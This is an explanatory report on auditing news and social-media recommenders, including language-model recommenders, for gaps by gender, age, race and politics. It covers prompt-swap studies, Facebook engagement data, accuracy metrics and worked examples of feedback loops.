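When the recommender is a language model, an auditor can keep a reader's whole history fixed and change a single word in the prompt. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) did this for news and job recommendations. They took 300 readers from MIND, the Microsoft News dataset, and 300 users of the job site CareerBuilder. For each person, they gave a model ten items from the history and asked for five titles that might suit "this user".

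They then repeated the request, replacing "this user" with "him", "her" or "them" to imply gender, or with a social role to imply age. The news prompts used six roles: high school student, college student, working professional, parent of young children, retired individual and senior citizen. The models were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all small models that anyone can download. The researchers set them to choose the most probable next word every time, so random variation between runs could not explain a change.

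One measure of similarity between the two lists is the Jaccard score:

similarity = items in both lists ÷ items in either list

Two lists of five with three titles in common score 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. Rotar and colleagues averaged this score over all 300 people for each pronoun or role, then measured unfairness as the highest average minus the lowest. If the "him" lists had an average similarity of 0.60 to the neutral lists and the "her" lists 0.45, with "them" in between, the gap would be 0.15. The table shows the gaps for the ordinary prompts, before the researchers added instructions to avoid bias.

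| Task and trait | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, gender | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.035 |
| News, age | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Jobs, gender | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Jobs, age | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.354 |

On this measure, gender mattered more than age for news but less than age for jobs. Gender also mattered more than age for news in all three models on a second similarity measure, which counts titles with related meanings as similar even if their words differ.

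The models did respond to age when recommending news, even though the age gaps were tiny. Naming any of the six roles changed the news list so much that almost nothing in it matched the neutral list. Average similarity to the neutral list was therefore close to zero for every role, and so was the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The score would have looked perfect even if the lists for a student and a pensioner had nothing in common. Age moved the news lists further from the neutral list than gender did. An auditor who wants to compare students with pensioners should compare their lists directly.

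The age roles also made the news recommendations less suitable for some readers. Rotar and colleagues compared the categories of the recommended stories with those of stories the person had clicked, on a scale where higher is better. Mistral scored 0.577 with "this user". Changing this to "her" or "him" made almost no difference, but "a parent of young children" cut the score to 0.458. Llama's score fell from 0.609 to 0.506 for "a working professional", while Gemma's scores barely changed. The clicks in the prompt were the same each time, so Mistral and Llama appear to have relied on the role partly in place of the click history.

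Part of the change may come from rewording the prompt rather than from the demographic detail, which would be less worrying. The models wrote the titles themselves instead of choosing from a list, and almost any rewording can lead a model to write different titles. Replacing "this user" with "a retired individual" is a bigger edit than replacing it with "her". A control phrase of similar length with no demographic meaning, such as "a registered individual", would show how much of the change comes from the rewording alone.

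Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, gave the model 500 items to choose from to avoid invented titles. They tested films, music and colleges rather than news, and gave the model no history, only a trait such as gender or nationality. Lists from the version of Gemma 3 that they compared most closely with Llama had an average Jaccard similarity to the neutral list of 0.73 for songs and 0.45 for films, or roughly 17 and 12 shared items in lists of 20.

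They also found that the film lists for a user with no stated background resembled those for Western users. This is a problem for every test that uses a neutral prompt as its baseline. If a model gives an unnamed reader the same list it would give a Western man, women's lists will look biased and men's will not, even if neither group's list is better.

### Whose posts language models select

All the tests described so far varied the reader. Pagan and colleagues instead varied the information models had about the people who wrote the posts, and the models ranked the posts for no specific reader. Their results can show that a group of authors gets less attention, but not that a group of readers gets different news.

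The researchers used 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had reported their gender, age, race and other traits in a survey. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, a model received 100 posts and picked ten. The researchers used six instructions, from a plain "Rank these posts" to requests for popular, informative or controversial ones, and gave the models five amounts of information. They ran 100 trials for each of the 90 combinations of model, instruction and amount of information, using the same sets of posts for every combination.

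Even when the models were given only the text, they still favoured some groups. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among rejected ones, while the share by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. All three models chose too few posts by Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women.

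Much of this comes from subject matter. With the plain instruction, news and social issues were 27.6 points more common among the chosen posts than among the rest. These subjects accounted for 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Suppose a model picks 17% of news posts and 6% of all others, rates that would produce about the same topic gap. The chance that it picks a post is then

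aged 65 and over: 0.487 × 17% + 0.513 × 6% = 11.4%

aged 18 to 24: 0.153 × 17% + 0.847 × 6% = 7.7%

Posts by the oldest authors are about half as likely again to appear, although the model has no idea how old anyone is.

Pagan and colleagues then compared posts with similar topics, lengths, tones and styles to see whether the group differences would disappear. Before this adjustment, 78 of the associations between a model's choices and a demographic group were statistically significant. The adjustment shrank the typical one by about a third, and 25 were no longer significant. Gender differences became smaller but remained for all three models. The shortage of Black authors remained significant only for Claude.

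The remaining differences could come from features of the writing that the researchers didn't measure, or from a model recognising the author's group. When the researchers asked Claude to guess authors' gender from single posts, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female". For race it did no better than always answering "white". The other two models mostly refused to guess. A model can respond to signs of identity without being able to name the group, so this test doesn't show which explanation is right.

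Next, the researchers added each post's likes and reposts and its author's follower count, then the author's demographic traits. The table compares the typical skew when the models had only the text with the skew when they had all of this information. A positive figure means the group had a larger share of the chosen posts than of the rejected ones.

| Authors | Text only | Text, platform data and stated traits |
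| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | +4.0 points | +8.2 points |
| Centrist | −5.0 points | −9.1 points |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 points | +1.0 points |
| High school education | −3.2 points | −5.7 points |
| Highest income group | +3.7 points | +6.8 points |
| Black | −2.1 points | −2.4 points |

Most of the increases came from the platform data (likes, reposts and follower counts), and naming the traits as well added little. When the instruction asked for engaging posts, for instance, the text contributed 29% of the total skew, the platform data 58% and the stated traits 13%. For controversial posts, the text contributed 72% and the stated traits again 13%.

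This doesn't quite show that models ignore identity. Pagan and colleagues always added the traits last, after the text and the platform data, so they didn't test the effect of adding a stated race or gender to the text alone. The result is also an average over many groups. For requests for informative posts, the traits added slightly more skew than the platform data did.

The instruction also had a large effect. Men's share of the chosen posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rest when the models were told to pick controversial posts, but almost the same when they were told to pick popular ones. An audit that used only one instruction could therefore find a serious gender gap or none, depending on which it used.

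In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The paper's headline figure of 540,000 is the number of posts the models considered, of which they selected 54,000. The most consistent pattern was that the models favoured polarised posts, even when instructed only to rank the posts.

For X, the researchers also looked at author demographics, which they had to infer using two other language models that read people's profiles and posts. Left-leaning authors were over-represented by about 9 points. Gender differences were small. Claude under-represented women by about 4 points, while GPT-4o Mini and Gemini over-represented them by 1 to 2 points.

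Inferred labels are a serious weakness here, because the same words may have led one model to label an author left-leaning and another to choose the post. The later study avoids this circularity by using survey answers. Both studies found that models over-select left-leaning authors, that Claude favours men and that GPT-4o Mini favours women. Their results differ on Gemini's treatment of women and on right-leaning authors, who were under-represented in *Polarization by Default* but slightly over-represented in the later study. The cause of these differences is unclear because the studies used different posts, labels and Gemini versions.

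The later sample also has limits. Nearly 79% of the people who wrote its posts were white and only 17 were Asian, so the estimates for small groups are imprecise. Most posts had no likes, which makes them very different from the posts a recommender usually chooses from to fill a busy feed.

### How real use differs

Scripted accounts behave much more regularly than people. Tan and colleagues' accounts were scripted to make one in five of their clicks on political news, however little of it YouTube offered. A person who sees less politics may click less of it and then be shown still less, or may search for it. Fixing the share of political clicks kept the comparison clean, but it also prevented the two groups from reacting differently to their feeds. The accounts also played most of each video, whereas a study of viewing histories cited by Mosnar and colleagues found that real TikTok users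 leave most videos unfinished.

Demographic signals also tend to occur together. A woman's account may have a female first name, female friends, a particular set of followed pages and years of clicks. Changing only the gender setting on an empty account could have no effect even if all these signals together have a large one, so a null result from a new account is weak evidence about an established one. In prompt tests, the added signal can conflict with the rest of the profile. Rotar and colleagues added "a retired individual" to the histories of readers whose real ages they didn't know. Some of the resulting readers would be very unusual, and a model may not respond to them as it would to actual pensioners.

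These studies also tested language models without many of the components of a real service. Pagan and colleagues note that real systems combine ranking with a search for candidate posts, a model of the user and feedback from earlier sessions. Each of these could strengthen or weaken the skew.

Audit results also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits more than three years later and found that watching a video had the strongest effect on what TikTok showed next, whereas one of the original studies had found that following an account did. They also got completely different findings from the same data when they used another measure. The replication took about nine person-months, partly because changes to TikTok's website had broken the original methods. An auditor who wants to know whether a platform has fixed a gap should therefore keep the scripts running from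 the start, with the same accounts, clicks and measures, instead of rebuilding the experiment later.

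## Measuring how groups respond and how well recommendations fit them

Click counts combine how many stories a site showed a group with how readily the group opened them:

clicks on a topic = stories shown × click-through rate

The table applies this to sport on three invented sites, with averages per visit.

| Site | Men: shown × rate | Men's clicks | Women: shown × rate | Women's clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
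| 1 | 30 × 10% | 3 | 15 × 10% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 × 15% | 3 | 20 × 7.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 15 × 20% | 3 | 30 × 5% | 1.5 |

Men click on twice as much sport as women on all three sites, so an auditor who has only the clicks can't tell the sites apart. On site 1, both groups open a tenth of the sport they see, and men click on more only because the site shows them twice as much. On site 2, both groups see the same amount, but men open twice as much of it. On site 3, women see more sport than men but open less of it.

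The auditor should also compare click-through rates one topic at a time. Suppose everyone on site 1 sees 60 stories a visit and opens 10% of the sport stories and 4% of the others. Men see 30 sport stories, so they open 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 stories, or 7.0%. Women see 15 sport stories, so they open 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3, or 5.5%. Both groups respond identically to each kind of story, but men have a higher overall rate because they are shown more sport.

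### Views, clicks and shares on Facebook

Facebook's URL dataset gives researchers totals for both exposure and response by group of users. It covers links posted publicly about 100 times or more, starting in 2017. For each link and month, it gives the number of views, clicks and shares by age and gender and, for Americans, by a political score based on the pages they follow. A view means that a post with the link appeared in someone's feed. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues point out in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2025) that the dataset doesn't give the number of people in each group. Researchers can therefore calculate clicks per view, but not views per person.

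Facebook added random noise to every count to protect privacy. For views, the noise has a standard deviation of 2,228, which would swamp the count for a little-read link in a single month. It matters much less in large totals, because the errors partly cancel out. When researchers add up r counts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 2,228 × √r

For 10,000 counts that is about 437,000 views, or 0.4% of a total of 100 million.

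*Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) used the data to compare two sets of doubtful links with all 9.2 million links that circulated mainly in the United States. One set was 6,838 links that Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated at least partly false, and the other was 108,408 links from low-quality news sites. Both sets got a larger share of their views from men, people aged 55 and over, and people on the political right than the average link did.

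The groups differed less in their click rates. Users clicked on about 6% of all links they saw and 8–9% of the doubtful ones. Political leaning made little difference to either rate. Older adults clicked more than younger ones on every kind of link, but the age difference was no larger for doubtful links. Bailey and colleagues summarise this as roughly equal clicking regardless of demographics, which fits the results for politics better than those for age. They left gender out of their detailed breakdowns because it didn't change their conclusions.

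Groups can have similar click-through rates without being equally interested, because Facebook tries to show people posts they are likely to click. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women each have a 10% chance of opening a story, and nobody else would open it. If Facebook showed the story only to those 600 people, the click-through rate would be 10% for both genders, although interest was twice as common among men. Bailey and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results.

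The data also left out the half of American users who had no political score, a serious fault that Facebook disclosed in September 2021. Bailey and colleagues' results therefore describe only the other half. In *Cracking Open the News Feed*, Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) repeated their own analysis after Facebook corrected the data. The missing users had accounted for about 41% of views and 23% of shares in their sample, but restoring them didn't change the main patterns in viewing and sharing. Guess, Aslett and colleagues didn't analyse clicks, so their findings offer only indirect reassurance about Bailey and colleagues' click-through rates.

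Guess and colleagues studied 966,591 news links from 2018. They counted an outlet as low-credibility if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored it under 60 out of 100. The table compares the oldest users with those aged 25 to 34, whom the researchers chose as a baseline because the youngest adults used Facebook less.

| Measure | Aged 25–34 | Aged 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-credibility outlets' share of news views | 8% | 18% |
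| Low-credibility outlets' share of news shares | 11% | 20% |
| Political stories' share of news shares | 22% | 56% |
| Clickbait headlines' share of news shares | 26% | 24% |

The first two rows separate exposure from response. For the oldest users, the ratio of low-credibility to credible news was 18:82 in views and 20:80 in shares. Per view, they therefore shared low-credibility links about 1.1 times as often as credible ones:

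(20 ÷ 80) ÷ (18 ÷ 82) = 1.14

The same calculation gives 1.42 for people aged 25 to 34. On these figures, older users' shares contained more low-credibility news because their feeds did, not because they were less selective about what they shared. The calculation is rough, since people may have found some of the articles they shared outside Facebook. It also can't explain the large age gap in political sharing, because Guess and colleagues didn't publish matching figures for views of political content.

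Sharing an article is weak evidence that someone has read it. Bailey and colleagues found that people hadn't clicked on the link in about 42% of shares.

Evidence on race is older and weaker. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (Reis, Kwak and colleagues, 2017) studied 16,382 Americans who shared articles from five large outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the BBC, in the summer of 2016. White people made up 79% of this group but 67% of a larger sample of people who had shared links of any kind. The figures for Black people were 10% and 15%, and for men 55% and 48%. A face-recognition program guessed race and gender from profile photos, and the researchers discarded about 70% of users because the program couldn't find a single clear face. The study also counted only five outlets as news and had no record of what anyone's feed contained.

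For education, the evidence on response is thinner still, with little beyond the small difference in reading times that Amieur and colleagues found.

### People who avoid the news

Click-through rates leave out people who never open the app, because they are shown no stories. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men avoid a news app, and everyone else sees 50 stories a day and opens five. The click-through rate is 10% for both genders, but when avoiders are included, women open an average of three stories a day and men open four.

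Surveys help to fill this gap. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42% of people across 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoid the news, about the same as in 2025 but up from 29% in 2017.

In Australia in 2025, a smaller share of women than men used online news (41% compared with 53%) and print news (14% compared with 25%), according to *Women Turning Away from News*, which draws on a University of Canberra report. It also reports that 71% of women avoid news. The Reuters Institute's figure is much lower, at 42%, perhaps because the 71% includes people who avoid news only occasionally, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly.

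To find out why women avoid news more than men, Toff and Palmer (2019), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in News Avoidance*, interviewed people in the United Kingdom who used little or no news. They give two main explanations. One is that many women have less time and emotional energy for news because they do more of the work of caring for others. The other is that women often see news, especially political news, as made for men. Interviews like these are good at finding reasons but can't show how common each one is.

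The two explanations call for different remedies. If women skip long political stories because they have only ten minutes free, a short summary might help. If they skip these stories because the coverage seems to be by men and about men, a recommender can do little until editors commission different coverage. The clicks would look the same in both cases, and a model trained on them would learn to show women less politics.

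Age differences are clearer. *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,560 American adults conducted for the Pew Research Center in December 2025. Among those under 30, 73% said they mostly get news because they happen to come across it, while the same share of those aged 65 and over said they mostly get it because they are looking for it. In the youngest group, 35% thought it extremely or very important to get news regularly, compared with 65% in the oldest.

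Younger people also get less out of the news they see. Among adults under 50, 57% said the amount of news wears them out, compared with 46% of older adults, and 52% said most of it isn't relevant to their lives, compared with 44%. In 2019, answers to a similar question about news fatigue did not differ by age. One in five people under 30 said news was hard to understand, slightly more than in other age groups.

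A gap in exposure therefore probably matters more for young people. If a feed stops showing election news, a pensioner may well read about the election elsewhere, but a 22-year-old who relies on coming across news is less likely to.

### Whether social feeds narrow or widen the gap

Social feeds might narrow the gap between people who follow the news and people who don't, because so many people come across news by accident. The Reuters Institute's figures give this some support. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. Some of them might never visit a newspaper's website.

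Kümpel (2020), in *The Matthew Effect in Social Media News Use*, argues that the gap between people who are interested in news and people who aren't may widen instead. The title refers to a line in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. People who are interested in news follow more outlets, have friends who share more stories, and are more likely to open the stories they come across. The ranking software then uses their clicks to show them more. People who aren't interested get fewer stories and scroll past most of them.

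A small invented example shows how the gap could grow even if nobody's interest changes. Two people each start with ten news stories a week. One opens 30% of them and the other 10%. Each week the feed adds one story for every click above two, or removes one for every click below two:

next week's stories = this week's stories + this week's clicks − 2

After four such changes, the first person gets about 16 stories a week and the second about five. Their click-through rates are still 30% and 10%, but the first now opens nine times as many stories as the second, up from three times at the start.

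Real feeds may not adjust this strongly, and Kümpel's argument depends on how much they do. The share of people whom the Reuters Institute classes as casual users, who have little interest in news and use it infrequently, rose from 16% in 2021 to 25% in 2026. That rise fits Kümpel's account, but falling interest has many possible causes, and a yearly survey of different people can't show whether feeds reduced anyone's interest. A better test would follow the same people for months and record both the news in their feeds and what they opened.

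An audit needs a different measurement for each side of this argument. The hopeful view is about whether uninterested people get any news at all, so the auditor should report how many readers in each group got none. Kümpel's concern is the gap between interested and uninterested people, so the auditor should also check whether that gap grows over time within each group. If young people are more often uninterested, a widening gap by interest will also widen the gap by age.

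### Who wants personalised news

People are less keen on personalised news than on personalised entertainment. In the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), which covers 27 markets, close to half of people were comfortable with sites that select news for them automatically, while majorities were comfortable with automatic selection for weather, music and online television. Comfort was lowest for social media and video feeds, at 54% among people under 35 and 38% among older people.

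Supporters said that personalised selection saves time and finds news relevant to them, and some trusted software more than editors to be unbiased. Some critics thought the software guessed their interests badly, while others feared that it guessed them too well and would hide important stories. More accurate predictions would therefore address the first complaint but add to the second.

Heavy social media users are more favourable to algorithmic feeds than Americans overall. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer feeds in chronological order and 26% prefer feeds chosen by an algorithm. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% prefer chronological order and 44% prefer the algorithm. Heavy users may have come to like the algorithm through use, or people who dislike it may spend less time on these sites. Either way,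 heavy users produce most of the clicks, so a platform that judges its feed by total clicks mostly measures the responses of users who are more likely to prefer it.

Personalisation also appeals least to the people publishers hope to win back with it. The Reuters Institute asked about several ways of adapting news with AI, such as summaries and customised homepages, and each interested fewer than 30% of people. Interest was considerably lower among frequent news avoiders and those least interested in news. The exception was people who avoid news because they find it hard to understand, who were especially interested in versions for different reading levels. Such versions could be more useful to some younger readers than a different choice of stories.

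People's reports of their own clicking are less reliable than logs. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 36% of people who get news on social media said they always or often click through to the original source. The figures were 42% for chatbots and 44% for search engines, though each describes a different set of users. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that younger people were more likely to say they click links in AI-generated search answers. Facebook logs, by contrast, show more clicking by older adults. Both findings could be true, since they concern different products and years, but an auditor shouldn't use survey answers to fill in a missing click-through rate.

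### Predicting hidden clicks

Recommendations can also suit one group better than another. Researchers usually measure this with an offline test, which needs only a log of past clicks. They hide some of each test reader's clicks, train a model on the rest, and use it to produce a ranked list. They then count how many of the hidden clicks are in the list and average the scores within each group. For news, hiding the most recent clicks is best, because otherwise the model can learn from stories published after the ones it has to predict.

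Suppose a reader has clicked ten stories and the researchers hide two of them. The model's top ten includes one of the two, in third place. This list counts as a hit because it contains at least one hidden click, and its recall is 50% because it recovered one of two. Another common score, NDCG, gives more credit for higher places. A hidden click in place i earns 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The total is then divided by the best possible one:

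NDCG = 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 0.31

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, an early comparison by age and gender, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) used records from about 359,000 users of the music site Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. They hid a fifth of each test user's artists or films to test how well recommenders could predict them. Average NDCG was lower for women than for men on both sites, and it fell steadily with age. The gender difference was less robust than the age difference because it was not statistically significant on two of the three accuracy measures for music and one of the three for films.

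Part of the explanation may be that the model had less data on some groups. When Neophytou and colleagues divided the Last.fm users into seven levels of activity, 24% of those aged 34 and over were in the lowest level and 9% in the highest. Among users aged 18 and under, 11% were in the lowest level and 17% in the highest. Men were also more likely than women to be in the highest level (16% versus 11%). The researchers then trained a second model to predict how accurate each person's recommendations would be. Activity was the best predictor, followed by how popular the person's tastes were, and both were better than any demographic attribute.

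The gaps may still be harmful. Neophytou and colleagues note that people may use a service less because it serves them badly. If so, comparing only equally active men and women could hide part of the problem, just as adjusting for followed pages could on Facebook, so an auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment for activity. The test also left out Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of the total, who may have been the hardest to serve.

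### Six algorithms on Norwegian news

Salcedo and Bellogín's comparison shows how far accuracy and fairness scores can diverge in news recommendation. Their log from the newspaper Adresseavisen records 3.1 million interactions by 640,502 readers in the first week of January 2017, an average of fewer than five each. They grouped the readers by device, operating system and country, not by gender or age. Country is a weak attribute here because most readers of a local paper in Trondheim are Norwegian, including some of those abroad. They grouped the articles by topic category, a second automatic classification, sentiment, subscriber-only status, and the author's gender as guessed from the name.

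To connect readers with articles, Salcedo and Bellogín used a measure called bias disparity. For one group of readers and one type of article, it is

(type's share of recommendations − type's share of clicks) ÷ type's share of clicks

A score of zero means the recommendations match the group's clicks. Their paper gives these scores for negative and other articles in three device groups, and the underlying percentages can be calculated from them. The table shows the share of each group's recommendations that were negative articles, and the proportion of all readers whose top ten included at least one hidden click.

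| Algorithm | Readers with a hit | Device group 1 | Device group 2 | Device group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers' own clicks | – | 26% | 21% | 25% |
| EASEᴿ | 12.3% | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| ItemKNN | 9.4% | 35% | 28% | 34% |
| BPRMF | 2.8% | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Most popular articles | 2.2% | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| Random | 0.54% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| NeuMF | 0.52% | 14% | 15% | 15% |

EASEᴿ and ItemKNN both recommend articles that tend to be read by the same people as the articles a reader has already chosen. BPRMF represents each reader and article as a short list of numbers, as Aftenposten's model does, and NeuMF is a neural network built on the same idea. NeuMF was no more accurate than random choice. Salcedo and Bellogín suggest that it had too few clicks per reader or poorly chosen settings, so this result is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

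The most-popular list had the worst bias disparity for negative articles, with scores of 1.1 to 1.6, which means it more than doubled their share in every group. But the resulting shares were almost the same across the three groups, with only two points between the highest and lowest. EASEᴿ scored close to zero and kept the groups about five points apart, as they were in the clicks. Low bias disparity is therefore a form of calibration, and a recommender can achieve it without moving closer to demographic parity.

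Averaging the scores can also hide problems, because scores above and below zero partly cancel out. A list with too many negative articles must have too few of other kinds, so it has scores of both signs. For the most-popular list, the six scores average 0.46, but their absolute values average 0.86.

On the measures that concern only articles, BPRMF's accuracy was the most uneven between male and female authors and between negative and other articles. NeuMF and the most-popular list scored lowest on giving relevant articles of different types an equal chance of ranking high. NeuMF did fairly well on evenness for most article types, but mainly because it found few hidden clicks of any type, so evenness scores mean little unless they are reported with accuracy.

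Salcedo and Bellogín report accuracy for all readers together, so we can't tell from their results whether phone users got better recommendations than desktop users. Comparing the two groups would only require averaging the existing scores within each one, and would be useful in any study of this kind.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal service

Even an accuracy score for each group can mislead, because readers can click only on what the old system showed them. Suppose everyone on a site would open 20% of public-affairs stories and 10% of celebrity stories. Over a month, the old feed showed each group a different mix of 90 stories:

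| | Public affairs: shown → clicked | Celebrity: shown → clicked | Most-clicked topic's share of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 60 → 12 | 30 → 3 | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |
| Group B | 10 → 2 | 80 → 8 | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |

A new model learns from this log to recommend public affairs to group A and celebrity stories to group B. When the auditor tests it on clicks it hasn't seen, it predicts the right topic 80% of the time for both groups, so the model looks fair.

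Once the model goes live, each group gets ten stories on its predicted topic. Group A's readers open two on average, and group B's open one. Group B's readers would also have opened two if they had received public-affairs stories, as group A did. The test didn't reveal this because it measured how well the model predicted clicks in the old feed, where group B rarely had the chance to click on public affairs.

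Click-through rates by topic would reveal the problem, since group B's was 20% for public affairs and 10% for celebrity stories. One could also build exposure into the accuracy test by giving each hidden click a weight of

1 ÷ chance that the old feed showed the story

If the month's pool had 100 stories on each topic, group B had a 10% chance of seeing a given public-affairs story and an 80% chance of seeing a given celebrity story. Its two public-affairs clicks count as 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20, and its eight celebrity clicks as 8 ÷ 0.80 = 10. Celebrity stories make up a third of group B's weighted clicks, so the new model's score for that group falls from 80% to 33%. Group A's score also falls, but only from 80% to 67%.

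The weights work only if the site recorded what it showed and chose stories roughly at random within each topic. They also make the result depend heavily on a few clicks. If one reader in group B had by chance opened three public-affairs stories instead of two, that reader's weighted total for the topic would rise from 20 to 30. And if the old feed never showed group B any public affairs, there would be no clicks to weight and no way to tell from the log what those readers had missed.

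## Separating reader preference from system design

Logs alone aren't enough to determine why groups get different news. Defenders of recommenders say that groups want different news and that a good system serves those preferences. Critics say that the system creates or enlarges the differences, and that the company then cites the resulting clicks as proof of what people wanted. A third view is that the dispute matters less than it seems, because people who get too little public-affairs news are badly informed whatever the reason.

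### The case for preference

Demographic groups differ in the pages they follow, even before software ranks their feeds. In Couto and Garimella's data, the share of posts that were political was twice as high on pages followed by the oldest Facebook users as on pages followed by the youngest. A feed that ignored such differences would waste many people's time. The economist Alex Tabarrok compared a ranking algorithm to an assistant who sorts your letters, and asked how many of the people complaining about a ranked Twitter feed don't use a junk-mail filter. Farrell (2016) quotes the comparison in *Facebook’s algorithms are not your friend* in order to reject it.

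People also behave as if ranking helps them. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, users spent more time on the site with a ranked feed than with a chronological one, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They add that economists tend to trust choices more than survey answers, which may not predict what people do. Someone who tells a researcher that they want more foreign news may be describing the reader they would like to be. If women open fewer political stories than men, an auditor who attributes the whole difference to the software disregards the women's own choices.

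In 2015, Facebook's researchers compared the effects of ranking and individual choice, in figures repeated by a post on the sociology site The Society Pages. They estimated that ranking removed 8% of the conservative content from liberals' feeds and 5% of the liberal content from conservatives' feeds. Liberals then clicked on 6% fewer opposing stories than expected, and conservatives on 17% fewer. The researchers concluded that individual choice played the larger role, but these figures support that only for conservatives. The two effects also overlap, because earlier clicks influence the ranking.

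### The case for design

Critics can accept that tastes differ and still argue that the same tastes could produce gaps of very different sizes, depending on the system's design.

Sorting alone can turn a tiny difference in a reader's interests into a large difference in what they see. Suppose a model predicts that a reader has a 10.1% chance of opening any sports story and a 10.0% chance of opening any political story. If the site sorts by these predictions, every sports story goes above every political one. A reader who looks at ten stories then sees only sport, although their interest in the two topics is almost equal. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) make a general version of this argument in *Automating Automaticity*.

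What people read also depends on what they are offered. In an experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, Ro'ee Levy offered a third of participants subscriptions to liberal outlets on Facebook, a third subscriptions to conservative outlets, and the rest nothing. People were quite willing to subscribe to outlets from the other side, and they then visited those outlets' websites much more often than the control group did. Because Levy assigned the offers at random, prior taste can't explain the extra visits. The result shows that reading habits aren't fixed, although it doesn't show whether Facebook's ranking caused any particular gap.

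Even accounts with no preferences of their own can end up with different news. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, the first source an automated Twitter account followed strongly affected the politics of what it later saw and posted. Accounts that started with a right-leaning source stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with a left-leaning one drifted towards the centre.

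The company also decides which behaviour counts as a sign that a user wants something, for example by giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like. The post on The Society Pages objects that talk of "giving users what they want" plays down the interests of the people who design the site. Tabarrok's assistant works for the owner of the letters, but a platform that sells advertising gains from whatever keeps people scrolling, which may include quarrels they would rather have missed.

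### Why a shortage can matter whatever its cause

A badly informed vote affects other people in the same way whether the voter scrolled past the election coverage or never received it. An official who learns that many people in a town missed a health warning would want to reach them before finding out whose fault it was. On this view, an auditor needs only exposure records and a minimum standard, which are much easier to get than proof of a cause.

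The cause of a difference still matters when a publisher chooses a remedy. Showing more political stories will help readers who were never shown any, but it will do little for readers who already scroll past them.

### How a two-point difference grows

Preference and design can combine, as in this invented example. Groups A and B both start with feeds that are half politics. Group A opens 12% of the political stories it sees and 10% of the others, while group B opens 10% of both. After each round, the site sets each group's mix of stories to match that group's clicks in the round.

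If group A sees 100 stories, it opens 6 of the 50 political ones and 5 of the 50 others. Politics is 6 of its 11 clicks, so its next feed is 54.5% politics. For any current share p, the rule is

next share = 0.12p ÷ (0.12p + 0.10(1 − p))

Group B opens five of each, so its feed stays at 50%.

| After round | Group A: politics in feed | Group B: politics in feed | Group A: clicks per 100 stories |
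| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50% | 11.0 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 50% | 11.1 |
| 3 | 63.3% | 50% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 71.3% | 50% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 86.1% | 50% | 11.7 |

Readers' tastes stay constant throughout. Each round multiplies the ratio of political to other stories in group A's feed by 1.2, so the political share keeps rising towards 100%. After five rounds, the political shares of the two groups' feeds differ by 21.3 percentage points, but group A has gained less than half a click per 100 stories.

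The loop works in the other direction too. If a group opened 8% of the political stories it was shown and 10% of the other stories, the share of politics in its recommendations would fall from 50% to 24.7% after five rounds. If the site had promised everyone at least 30% politics, this group would drop below the minimum in the fourth round because of a difference in click-through rates that few people would notice.

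Other designs would produce much smaller gaps from the same readers. If the site set the mix by click-through rates instead of numbers of clicks, group A's share would be 12 ÷ (12 + 10) = 54.5% in every round. If only a fifth of the places followed clicks and the rest stayed at half politics, the share would settle at about 51.1%.

In real feeds, the growth may slow if readers tire of politics, or speed up if they become more interested as they follow a story. It also depends on the length of a round. Aftenposten, for example, retrains its model every three hours, and each retraining replaces less than 1% of the period the model learns from.

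### How much of the gap counts as preference

After five rounds, group A's feed has 21.3 percentage points more politics than group B's. Whether that is too much depends on what the auditor compares it with. The table assumes that group A's readers say they want 60% politics and group B's say they want 50%.

| Benchmark | Politics for A | Politics for B | Gap due to preference | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
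| Same mix for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 21.3 points |
| Clicks when both topics get equal exposure | 54.5% | 50% | 4.5 points | 16.8 points |
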